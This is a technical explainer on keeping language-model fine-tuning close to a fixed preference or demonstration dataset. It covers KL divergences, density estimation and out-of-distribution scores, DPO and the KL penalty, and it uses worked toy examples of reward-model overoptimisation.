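# Keeping language-model fine-tuning close to a fixed preference or demonstration dataset

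## What a fixed dataset tells the model and what it leaves open

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could follow a given text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The result, a base model, continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Asked for the capital of France, it may add a question about the capital of Germany, as Lambert illustrates in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Fine-tuning trains the base model further so that it answers instead. People write example answers or compare model-written ones, and the developers adjust the model to fit these examples or comparisons.

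In many projects, the collection of preference or demonstration data ends before training starts, because labels cost money or because the developers downloaded a dataset that somebody else released. Such a fixed dataset covers a very small part of what the model could write, and most of the problems described below come from the outputs it doesn't cover.

### Policy, demonstrations and comparisons

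The field takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and reward. It calls the language model a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) define the situation as the text so far and the action as the next token, which is added to the text to form the new situation. After "The color of the sky", a policy might choose "is" and then "blue". The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so one can also treat the response as a single choice and write π(y | x) for the probability that policy π gives response y to prompt x.

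The correspondence lacks a reward. A game of Go has a winner, but nothing comparable scores a helpful email, so developers have to use human data instead. The usual textbook example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built with about 40 contractors and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). For roughly 13,000 training prompts, they used *demonstrations*, responses that a person wrote to show the desired behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then raises the probability of each demonstrated response, token by token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a response with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss because they want the model to learn to answer users rather than predict what they write.

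The contractors also ranked model-written responses, between four and nine for each prompt, on about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses breaks up into K(K − 1)/2 *preference pairs*, each with a chosen and a rejected response. To turn pairs into scores, almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r and that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

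P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-reward response's chance rises to 73% when the gap is 1 and 95% when it is 3. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every reward changes none of them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set the average score of the demonstrations to 0.

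A *reward model* is a network that estimates r. Developers commonly take a language model and attach a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents a more recent dataset of human comparisons along with reward models of this type, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose added layer computes the score at the token that ends the response. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the pairs.

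A reward model predicts preferences about as well as the labels allow on responses like those in the data. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Its reward models predicted the choices of labellers who supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers left out of training with 69.6% accuracy. But a reward model also scores responses unlike any in the dataset, and those scores look no different from the rest. Training then adjusts the policy to raise the reward model's score for its responses, usually with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the policy to the preference pairs.

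### The reference model and the data distribution

That starting point is usually the *reference model*, a frozen copy that the developers use to measure how far the policy has moved. In most cases it is the model produced by SFT. The *data distribution* is whatever process produced the responses in the dataset.

Theoretical work often assumes that the reference model generated the responses in the dataset. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) assumes this for both responses in every pair, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure the same way. In practice, the responses may come from other models. Lambert reports that the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the chosen responses from an outside model, Qwen 3 32B,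 and the rejected ones from a much smaller model in the same family, Qwen 3 0.6B. A response can then be common in the dataset but rare under the reference model, or the reverse, which makes the reference model's probabilities a rather poor record of what the labellers looked at.

### KL divergence in both directions

The standard measure of distance between two distributions is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

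KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ), summed over all responses y.

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the log-ratio of P's probability to Q's, averaged over P. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. People who train models often call it a distance, although it isn't strictly one because it is not symmetric. *Reverse KL* puts the trained policy first, so it averages over the policy's own responses. *Forward KL* puts the reference model or the data distribution first.

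Take a prompt with two possible responses, to which the reference model gives 0.99 and 0.01. Training moves the policy to 0.5 and 0.5. With natural logarithms,

reverse KL = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614

forward KL = 0.99 · log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637

Reverse KL is larger because the policy now gives, half the time, a response that the reference model almost never gave. Suppose instead that the reference model gives each response half the time and the policy has nearly abandoned one of them. The two values then swap, with reverse KL at 0.637 and forward KL at 1.614. Reverse KL is therefore more sensitive to responses the policy has newly adopted, and forward KL is more sensitive to responses it has dropped.

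Minimising the SFT loss also minimises forward KL from the data distribution. Lambert shows this by splitting the logarithm in KL(data ‖ π) into two parts. The part that involves only the data is constant, and the rest is exactly the SFT loss, so minimising forward KL requires only the dataset. Reverse KL requires fresh responses from the policy but no labels, since the two models' probabilities are enough to compute it. A developer with a fixed dataset can therefore measure how far the policy has moved even where nobody can measure whether its responses are good.

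### The answers that nobody judged

Ouyang and colleagues could gather more comparisons on the responses of their current best policy, refit the reward model, and train again, though in practice most of their comparisons still came from the earlier SFT models. If the policy picked up a bad habit that the reward model scored highly, labellers would see it in the next round and mark it down. With a fixed dataset, the reward model scores the policy's new answers but no person checks them, so the habit goes uncorrected.

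In reinforcement learning this is the *offline* setting. Sun and van der Schaar identify its central difficulty as the learner's inability to explore behaviour that the dataset does not contain. Their general definition also assumes that the learner does not know how its environment responds, which fits a robot better than a language model. A language model's environment only appends tokens, and the model can sample as many alternative responses as the compute budget allows, but the dataset provides no judgements of their quality.

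Demonstrations leave a similar gap because they record what one person wrote, but not whether another response would have been harmful or just as good. Since probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of the demonstrated response must lower the probability of others, and the SFT loss does not depend on which ones.

A toy case shows how much can go wrong with comparisons. One prompt has three possible responses.

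| Response | Reference model's probability | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.099 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | 10 |

The reference model's expected true reward is 0.9 · 1 + 0.099 · 0 + 0.001 · 0 = 0.9. The best possible policy always answers A and gets a true reward of 1, only 0.1 more. A policy that maximises the reward model's score always answers C and gets a true reward of 0.

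Ordinary fitting can produce a score of 10 for C. Suppose the developers sample 500 pairs from the reference model. C appears once on average among those 1,000 responses, and there is about a 37% chance that it does not appear at all. If it is absent, its score depends entirely on how the network extrapolates from other responses. If it appears once, its opponent is most likely A, and a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards will still prefer C 27% of the time. If C wins that comparison and the scores can vary separately, the likelihood keeps increasing as C's score rises, so only early stopping or some added restraint keeps the score from rising further.

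### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

Overfitting, in the usual sense, means that a model has learned quirks of its training examples, so its accuracy on them rises while its accuracy on held-out examples from the same source falls. Ouyang and colleagues used held-out data to detect this problem and check their fix. When they shuffled all their comparison pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because pairs from one ranking share responses. When they instead put all the pairs from a prompt into one training step, validation accuracy improved a good deal.

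Held-out data would not reveal the fault in the toy case. C occurs in about two of every thousand pairs from the reference model, so a reward model that is badly wrong about C can still score well on a held-out test. Its score is too high by only 0.001 · 10 = 0.01 when averaged over the reference model's responses, but by 10 when averaged over the responses of a policy that always answers C. This is why Huang and colleagues call overoptimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls, a counterfactual problem. It concerns what would have happened had the model answered differently, which a second sample of the same answers cannot settle.

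Lambert distinguishes overfitting from overoptimisation slightly differently. He treats overfitting as a matter of held-out error on the same task, whereas in overoptimisation the policy does get better at its assigned objective, but that objective was never quite the right one. The two accounts are compatible but point to different faults, both of which Rafailov and colleagues list. A reward model may be wrong because the policy has moved outside the region the labels cover. It may also have learned a spurious regularity inside that region, such as a preference for length, which the labels themselves support. Staying close to the data directly addresses the first fault but can only limit the damage from the second, since that error is in the data from the start. The toy case involves only the first fault, so it makes any method that restrains the policy look more effective than it would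 be if both were present.

Huang and colleagues also ask whether any method could do better. The dataset may not contain enough information, or existing methods may make poor use of what it does contain. In the toy case, the data do not reveal that C is worth 0, but they do show that C is rare and therefore that its score of 10 is based on very little evidence. A method can take this into account without learning what C is worth.

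### Close to what?

"Close to the data" can mean at least three things. A policy may give high probability to the responses in the dataset. It may have a small KL divergence from the frozen reference model. Or it may stay close to the original base model and so keep the abilities that came from pretraining, including on prompts outside the fine-tuning set.

When the reference model was trained on the same dataset, the two are close to each other and easy to confuse. They differ when someone other than the reference model wrote the responses. Suppose that, in the toy case, C is an excellent answer and every human demonstration consists of it. Staying close to the dataset then requires giving C most of the probability, roughly a thousandfold increase, which staying close to the reference model rules out.

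SFT moves the reference model away from the base model. Ouyang and colleagues trained on their demonstrations for 16 epochs (passes through the data) to produce the kind of model they later used as a reference. A policy that stays at the reference model keeps any changes this training made to the base model's abilities. Lambert notes that developers also sometimes use an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint as the reference. The KL divergence measured at each of several stages can then be modest while the total distance from the base model grows.

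An InstructGPT experiment shows that even a penalty for moving away from the base model may not preserve its abilities. Reinforcement learning had lowered scores on public language tests, including the reading-comprehension sets DROP and SQuAD. Ouyang and colleagues penalized the 1.3-billion-parameter model for KL divergence from the pretrained model, raising the penalty to 100 times its default strength. Scores on the two tests remained below their original levels, and the reward on validation prompts dropped sharply. Mixing pretraining text into the updates with enough weight did recover the lost scores. A likely reason, though the experiment does not isolate it, is that the penalty compared the two models only on responses to the training prompts, whereas the pretraining text covered a much wider range of text.

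## Estimating how probable a response is under the dataset

To keep a policy near a dataset, a developer needs to estimate how likely the process behind the dataset was to produce a given response. This requires fitting a probability model to the responses, because nearly every response longer than a few words occurs once or not at all, which is too rare to estimate its probability by counting. Statisticians call this density estimation, and SFT is a form of it.

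### From token probabilities to the loss

Write a response y as tokens y₁, …, y_T, where the last token marks the end. The chain rule of probability gives

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

This holds exactly for any distribution over texts, so a model that predicts one token at a time gives up nothing in principle. At each position the network outputs a number z_v, called a logit, for every token v in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, e^(z_v) / Σ e^(z_u). The SFT loss, averaged over the data distribution, is the cross-entropy, which exceeds the forward KL by an amount that does not depend on the model:

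cross-entropy = H(data) + KL(data ‖ π).

The entropy H(data) is the average of −log p_data(y | x). Nobody knows its value, so a loss of 50 per response could come from a perfect model of varied data or a poor model of data with little variation. A developer can compare two models on the same held-out responses, since the entropy cancels in the difference, but cannot tell from either loss how far that model is from the data.

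Forward KL also penalizes misplaced probability only slightly. Suppose a model copies the data distribution exactly, except that it moves 1% of its probability onto nonsense. Every real response keeps 99% of its probability, so the loss rises by −log 0.99, or about 0.01 per response. A density model can therefore reach a nearly optimal loss and still assign too much probability to some text that the dataset's writers would never have written.

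### What length does to the estimate

Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. The table compares four made-up responses, using natural logarithms.

| Response | Token probabilities | Total log-probability | Average per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and odd | 3 tokens at 0.01 | −13.8 | −4.61 | 100 |
| Long and ordinary | 200 tokens at 0.8 | −44.6 | −0.223 | 1.25 |
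| Long, slightly less predictable | 200 tokens at 0.75 | −57.5 | −0.288 | 1.33 |
| Long, with one bizarre token | 199 tokens at 0.8, one at 0.000001 | −58.2 | −0.291 | 1.34 |

By total probability, the short odd response is about 24 trillion times as likely as the long ordinary one. That ratio is correct for the exact strings, but total probability is a bad measure of how typical a response is. *Perplexity* corrects for length. It is e raised to the negative of the average log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 4 means an average uncertainty per token equal to that of choosing among four equally likely tokens. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, tried raw sentence probability as a measure of familiarity, found it highly sensitive to length, and used per-token perplexity instead.

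The length effect can be strong enough to reverse a model's apparent preference. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, then had it choose between pairs of sentences in proportion to their probabilities. It chose a sentence of 20 tokens or fewer over one of 30 or more about 97% of the time, although it would hardly ever generate a short sentence. When they replaced each probability with its per-token geometric mean, this rate fell to about 5%.

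Averaging can hide a single very unlikely token, as the last two rows show. The two responses have nearly the same perplexity, although one is a little less predictable throughout and the other is ordinary except for one token that had a one-in-a-million chance, perhaps a wrong dose in otherwise standard medical advice. In a response of 2,000 tokens, the same token would raise the perplexity only from 1.25 to 1.26.

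### Support as a matter of thresholds

The exponential function is never zero, so a softmax model gives every token, and therefore every finite text, a nonzero probability. A model that spread its predictions evenly over 50,000 tokens would give each text of 100 tokens a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. Strictly, the support of a language model is all finite text, so we have to choose a cut-off to say that a response lies outside it. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines text as *out-of-distribution* when its density under the training distribution falls below a threshold ε.

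The definition leaves the size of ε open. Hofmann and colleagues follow the usual practice in evaluations and set the cut-off so that 95% of held-out familiar examples pass. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) requires only that at least 80% pass, because even a carefully built dataset may contain many outliers. Neither figure is derived from the data. A cut-off on total probability also excludes long responses almost regardless of content, while a cut-off on perplexity accepts a response containing a bizarre token. Some training methods apply the cut-off to each next token instead, which avoids both problems but creates others.

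A response's absence from the dataset doesn't show how probable it is either. The ordinary 200-token response in the table has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. A dataset with a million answers to that one prompt would contain it, on average, 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ times, and real preference datasets hold only a handful of answers per prompt. Any estimate for such a response therefore depends on how the network generalises from other prompts and from fragments of other answers. The reward model in the previous section's toy case had the same weakness when it scored response C. A density model has more to learn from, since one response supplies hundreds of token predictions while one comparison supplies a single label, but it is still extrapolating.

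### When other models wrote the data

Many methods skip the fitting and use the reference model's probabilities as the density estimate. This works if the reference model generated the responses. UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, is a case where it didn't. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that its responses come from a pool of models, and that the pool includes proprietary ones such as GPT-4 whose logits outsiders cannot obtain. The data distribution is then a mixture,

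p_data(y | x) = w₁ p₁(y | x) + w₂ p₂(y | x) + …,

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares that each model contributed. To compute it, one would need every model's probability for every response.

Using the reference model instead can produce a very large error. Suppose that GPT-4 wrote a quarter of the responses, and that it gives some response a log-probability of −45 while the reference model gives it −80. GPT-4's contribution alone makes the response's log-probability under the dataset at least −45 + log 0.25 = −46.4, so the reference model underestimates the probability by a factor of at least e^33.6, about 4 × 10¹⁴. A penalty based on the reference model would then discourage the policy from producing text that is normal in the dataset. The reference model may also give too much probability to stock phrases that no model in the pool ever used, and a policy that stays close to it will keep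 producing responses unlike anything a labeller judged.

This also matters for theory, because the known guarantees against overoptimisation generally assume some relationship between the two distributions. Huang and colleagues assume that they are the same. Barla and colleagues describe another analysis of DPO with an added SFT term, which requires a baseline policy whose probabilities never exceed the data distribution's by a large factor. Nobody can check either condition directly for UltraFeedback, since both involve p_data. Barla and colleagues' own method doesn't require an estimate of p_data and relies on agreement between several separately trained policies.

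A simpler remedy is to fine-tune a model on the dataset's responses first and use the result as the reference. SFT needs only the text, so it can move the model towards the mixture without the source models' logits. The developer still has to decide which responses to include. A model meant to show where the labels carry information should be fitted to both the chosen and the rejected responses, because labellers judged both. But if that model is also the policy's starting point, training on the rejected responses teaches it to write the worse answers. Fitting only the chosen responses avoids this but makes the rejected ones look rarer than they are. One could train two models, one as the starting point and one to measure density, but this takes more compute.

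Even then the fitted model is an estimate, and a small model that has seen a few answers per prompt will not reproduce GPT-4's distribution. Repeated passes over the data raise the probability of the exact responses in it relative to equally typical ones that were not sampled, so the developer should check the fit on held-out responses. SFT can also make the model forget abilities it had before, and it may make the model worse at detecting unfamiliar text. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which pretrained models detected text from a different dataset better before fine-tuning than after. The survey is mostly about classifiers, so it is unclear how far this applies to models that write responses.

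### Does likelihood single out unfamiliar text?

Researchers usually test a density estimate by scoring a mix of familiar and unfamiliar examples. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar example is rated less probable than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, perfect separation gives 100%, and a value under 50% means that the estimate tends to rate unfamiliar examples as more probable than familiar ones.

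Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on one dataset and tested whether its perplexity could distinguish that dataset's text from another's. Perplexity worked well when the subject or style changed. After fine-tuning on short movie reviews, it distinguished them from longer IMDB reviews with an AUROC of 97.9%. Across twelve such pairs of datasets, it beat the usual alternative, a classifier's confidence in its own answer, eleven times. When the unfamiliar examples were news stories from the same source but in new categories, perplexity reached an AUROC of only 60.2%, compared with 78.9% for the classifier's confidence.

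GPT-2's probabilities did worse than chance at detecting unfamiliar text that contained repetition. One test set added the phrase "and true is true" five times to sentence pairs from the familiar data, and the AUROC dropped to 19.6%. On another set, whose sentence pairs were nearly identical except for an antonym, it was 4.5%. GPT-2 gave the altered text a higher probability than the genuine text because a repeated phrase is easy to predict after its first appearance. This failure is worrying for fine-tuning because a policy trained to write text that a density model rates as familiar could do so by repeating itself.

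Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, measured a different quantity that is also called perplexity. They fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC articles, gave it other kinds of text, and computed the perplexity of the summaries it wrote. The distributions for familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped heavily. Perplexity was lower on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on BBC articles, so its AUROC for detecting them as unfamiliar was 42.4%. The AUROC was 80% to 91% for forum posts and dialogues, but 34% to 66% in a similar test with a translation model.

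They also noticed that the summariser often wrote "All images are copyrighted" when given a CNN article. A stock sentence can have a low perplexity whatever the article is about. The perplexity of a model's own output measures how much probability the model assigned to its words, which can be high even when the words are wrong. Arora and colleagues' version, which scores text that somebody else wrote, is closer to what a developer needs to check whether a response resembles the dataset.

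### Distances between embeddings

Ren and colleagues proposed using the model's internal representations instead. A language model represents each token it reads or writes as a vector of several hundred numbers or more. Averaging these vectors over a text gives one vector z, an *embedding* of the whole text, and one can measure how far z lies from the embeddings of the training data.

The *Mahalanobis distance* answers this by fitting a Gaussian (a single bell-shaped cloud) with mean μ and covariance Σ to the training embeddings. Its squared form, which serves as the score, is

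(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much the training data vary along it. A deviation of 3 adds 9 to the score in a direction where their standard deviation is 1, but only 1 where it is 3. This score, computed on the summaries, reached an AUROC of 94.4% for the CNN and Daily Mail articles on which perplexity had done worse than guessing. Ren and colleagues raised it to 95.8% by subtracting the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to summaries of general web text, so that the score reflects closeness to the BBC data specifically. Every method did poorly on legal text in the translation test, with AUROCs between 35.5% and 51.1%. This may be because legal text shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did.

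A single Gaussian is a strong assumption, and Darrin and colleagues argue that it fails for text generation, where the embeddings form more than one cluster. The *nearest-neighbour* score avoids this assumption by using the distance from z to the closest training embeddings.

Both scores still average over tokens, which Hofmann and colleagues identify as the main weakness. In their toy example, each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages fall at the origin, so no score based on the average can separate the groups. Their method, AP-OOD, learns a set of weight vectors from the training data. For each vector, it computes an average of the text's tokens that gives more weight to tokens matching the vector, then compares this with the same kind of average over the training data. The score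 is the sum of the squared differences. If all tokens are weighted equally and there are enough weight vectors, the score reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

Hofmann and colleagues compared these scores on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a broad mixture of web pages, papers, code and other text. The first six columns give AUROC in percent. The last column gives the average share, across the five test sets, of unfamiliar text accepted when the cut-off is set to accept 95% of familiar text.

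| Score | 4chan | Company reports | Long-COVID articles | Clinical notes | Twitter | Mean | Unfamiliar text admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 65.1 | 48.3 | 89.5 | 85.9 | 99.2 | 77.6 | 59.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 35.3 | 54.7 | 75.5 | 75.7 | 97.9 | 67.8 | 76.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 39.3 | 59.4 | 70.6 | 75.6 | 81.5 | 65.3 | 89.6 |
| AP-OOD | 88.0 | 68.1 | 91.8 | 86.4 | 99.1 | 86.7 | 55.8 |

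AP-OOD's nine-point lead over perplexity comes almost entirely from 4chan and the company reports. On the other three sets, the two methods score within about two points of each other. At the customary cut-off, shown in the last column, even AP-OOD accepts more than half of the unfamiliar text. Perplexity's near-random result on company reports is consistent with its trouble with repetition, since such reports are full of standard wording, but Hofmann and colleagues did not test that explanation.

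### Why the rankings change between studies

Perplexity beats both older embedding scores on Pythia, but it comes last in Hofmann and colleagues' own summarisation test. Its mean AUROC there is 63.8%, compared with 86.0% for the Mahalanobis distance on the generated summaries, 88.5% for nearest neighbours and 96.4% for AP-OOD.

Part of the reason is probably that the tests score different text. For Pythia, Hofmann and colleagues scored the given text, as Arora and colleagues did. In summarisation they scored the model's output, so a confident stock sentence counts as familiar. They also point to how much freedom the task allows. An article has many good summaries, so the model spreads its probability over them and perplexity is high even on familiar articles. A sentence has fewer good translations, so high perplexity is a better sign that the input is unfamiliar. In their translation test,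 perplexity did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance, at 72.3% and 71.5% respectively.

The training data matter too. BBC articles resemble one another, so a single Gaussian may describe them tolerably, but one wide enough to cover the Pile will also cover a lot of text that the Pile doesn't contain. The Gaussian's poor fit can't be the only problem, because the nearest-neighbour score doesn't use a Gaussian and did slightly worse on Pythia. Averaging over tokens may do as much harm on Pythia, or 100,000 sample texts may be too few to represent such a broad corpus.

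Some of the disagreement has no clear cause. Ren and colleagues and Hofmann and colleagues both trained a translation model on the same English-French data and tested perplexity on the same collection of IT text, but the first group got an AUROC of 34.3% and the second got 91.3%. One model trained for 2 million steps and the other for 100,000, with different optimisers, and the published results do not show which difference was responsible. A score that worked in one study may therefore fail on another model, so developers should test it on their own model and dataset before relying on it. For an assistant, it is also not clear what the test should count as familiar, because, as Hofmann and colleagues note, the training distribution becomes ambiguous when training has several phases.

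Even a reliable detector of unfamiliar responses would not show whether those responses are bad. Arora and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on short movie reviews and tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. It classified 94.4% of them correctly, a slightly higher accuracy than on movie reviews, even though perplexity separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly. Darrin and colleagues found that out-of-distribution detectors may discard inputs a model handles well and keep ones it handles badly. Low density under the dataset means there is little evidence about a response, and further evidence might be favourable.

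### Preference learning as density estimation

Dumoulin and colleagues show that a reward model estimates a density too, though a different one. They suppose that an annotator carries an implicit preference distribution p*, which gives more probability to responses the annotator likes better, and chooses between two responses in proportion:

P(A preferred to B) = p*(A) / (p*(A) + p*(B)).

Psychologists call this the Luce choice rule. With r = log p*, it is the Bradley-Terry model again. The usual reward-model loss is the cross-entropy of the annotator's choices, and minimising it minimises the KL divergence from the annotator's choice probabilities to the model's. The loss is lowest when e^r is proportional to p*. On this reading, a reward model is a language model's log-probability without its normalising constant, and one could replace r with log π and train the policy to match p* directly.

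The theorem requires every pair of responses that p* covers to have some chance of appearing in a comparison, and it describes the minimum of the expected loss, not of the loss on a finite sample. A fixed dataset cannot meet these conditions. In a simulation by Dumoulin and colleagues, a small network closely recovered a two-peaked p* from 32,768 pairs drawn uniformly from an interval of numbers, but nobody can sample uniformly from all possible answers to a prompt.

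The earlier toy case shows what happens without that coverage. The true rewards correspond to a p* of 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212 for responses A, B and C, but the reward model's scores put 99.98% of the estimated p* on C, which the reference model almost never produced when it generated the pairs. In this case, the density estimated from annotators' preferences is most extreme where the density of the responses they were asked to compare is close to zero.

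The density view also brings out an ambiguity in what preference training aims at. DPO defines the reward as β log(π / π_ref), where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the price of moving away from it. If annotators follow the Luce rule, the best policy under the DPO loss is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p*(y)^(1/β).

Suppose the reference model assigns two responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the annotators' p* assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. With β = 1, the trained policy assigns each response 0.5. With β = 0.1, it assigns the second 99.9996%, far more than the 80% under p*. If annotators instead judge how much a response improves on what the reference model would be expected to write, the same loss recovers p* itself. The two assumptions can produce identical labels, so one cannot tell from the comparisons alone which is right.

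Both versions assume a single annotator, or many who share one distribution. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two people rating coffee by temperature, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot, without recording who gave which label. The fitted density peaked at lukewarm, which neither wanted. The same thing happened when they used two language models as annotators, one favouring short sentences and the other long ones. The model trained on their pooled choices wrote medium-length sentences far more often than either. With one simulated annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the trained model learned to write both. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) has since made it possible to fit more flexible densities to comparisons, by relating the gradient of the target's log-density to quantities that one can estimate from the comparisons. A more flexible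 density does not by itself solve the problem of mixed annotators, because the pooled labels still follow no single p*. Some of the disagreement among InstructGPT's labellers, which looks like noise, may therefore come from groups whose preferences are consistent but differ from one another.

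## The KL penalty

Most developers who train a policy against a reward model subtract a charge for distance from the reference model. For each prompt x, they look for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)), with responses y drawn from π.

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is the reverse KL multiplied by the penalty strength β. If β is 0.1, a change that increases the KL by one nat (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural) improves the objective only if it raises the average score by more than 0.1.

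### The best policy under the penalty

This objective has an exact solution. Leave out x to keep the notation short, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substitute this for r in the objective and the terms with π_ref cancel, which leaves

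J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. This best policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z. Nobody can compute it directly for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Developers approximate it by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the policy a little at a time.

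Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Training with the penalty is then a form of variational inference, which fits a manageable distribution to a posterior that is too hard to compute, here by minimising KL(π ‖ π*).

Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or splits it among several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. It differs from reward hacking because it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. It is a problem when users want variety, such as when they ask for ten short stories. Korbak and colleagues list studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising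 reward made the output less fluent and less varied. With the penalty, every response that the reference model could produce keeps some probability.

Korbak and colleagues also argue that the method succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward. Maximising reward alone leads to a degenerate model, whereas generative distributional control, which minimises forward KL to a target distribution and is not reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. This is a good reason to specify the target distribution before deciding how to reach it. It doesn't establish that π_ref · exp(r/β) is the right target, and they concede that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

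### What beta does in the toy case

In the earlier toy case, the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, but the reward model gives C a score of 10. At β = 1, the weights are 0.9 · e = 2.45, 0.099 and 0.001 · e¹⁰ = 22.03. Dividing by their sum gives C about 90% of the probability. The table shows the exact solution for several values of β.

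| β | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Average learned score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.907 | 0.090 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.93 | 0.907 |
| 4 | 0.912 | 0.078 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 1.01 | 0.912 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.057 | 0.086 | 0.31 | 1.71 | 0.857 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.004 | 0.896 | 5.9 | 9.06 | 0.100 |

The Bayesian reading helps explain the jump between the last two rows. The prior odds of C against A are 1 to 900. The score gap of 9 multiplies them by e^(9/β), which is about 9.5 at β = 4 and about 8,100 at β = 1. C overtakes A once 9 exceeds β · log 900, which happens when β falls below about 1.3. Being 900 times rarer than A gives only log 900, or 6.8 nats, of protection against C, and a large enough error in the score can always overcome that. A chi-squared penalty, which grows with the probability ratio itself,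 would penalize the same shift from A to C far more heavily.

The best β in this example is about 4.2, which gives a true reward of 0.912. The best possible policy gets 1, so even the best β achieves only about an eighth of the available improvement. The penalty must be strong enough to keep C rare, but that also limits the harmless shift from B to A.

The right value of β depends on how wrong the reward model is. If it gave C a score of 20, β = 4 would bring the true reward down to 0.82, worse than no training, and the best β would be about 12. If C's true reward matched its score of 10, β = 1 would give a true reward of 9.06 and β = 4 only 1.01. The developer cannot see the true reward, and the learned score always rises as β gets smaller, so choosing β well requires an outside check on quality, such as new human judgements.

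The formula also uses the same β for every response, so it gives C's barely tested score as much weight as A's well-tested one. A more careful Bayesian would discount C's score.

### How much behaviour can change for a given KL

A small KL does provide one general guarantee. Let f be any score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of f can differ between two distributions by at most their total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one set of responses. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance, so

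|average of f under π − average of f under π_ref| ≤ √(KL/2).

With a KL of 0.02 nats, accuracy on a prompt can change by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or ten percentage points. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, use a looser bound, √(2·KL), to argue that the amount a model drifts from the original limits how much it can forget.

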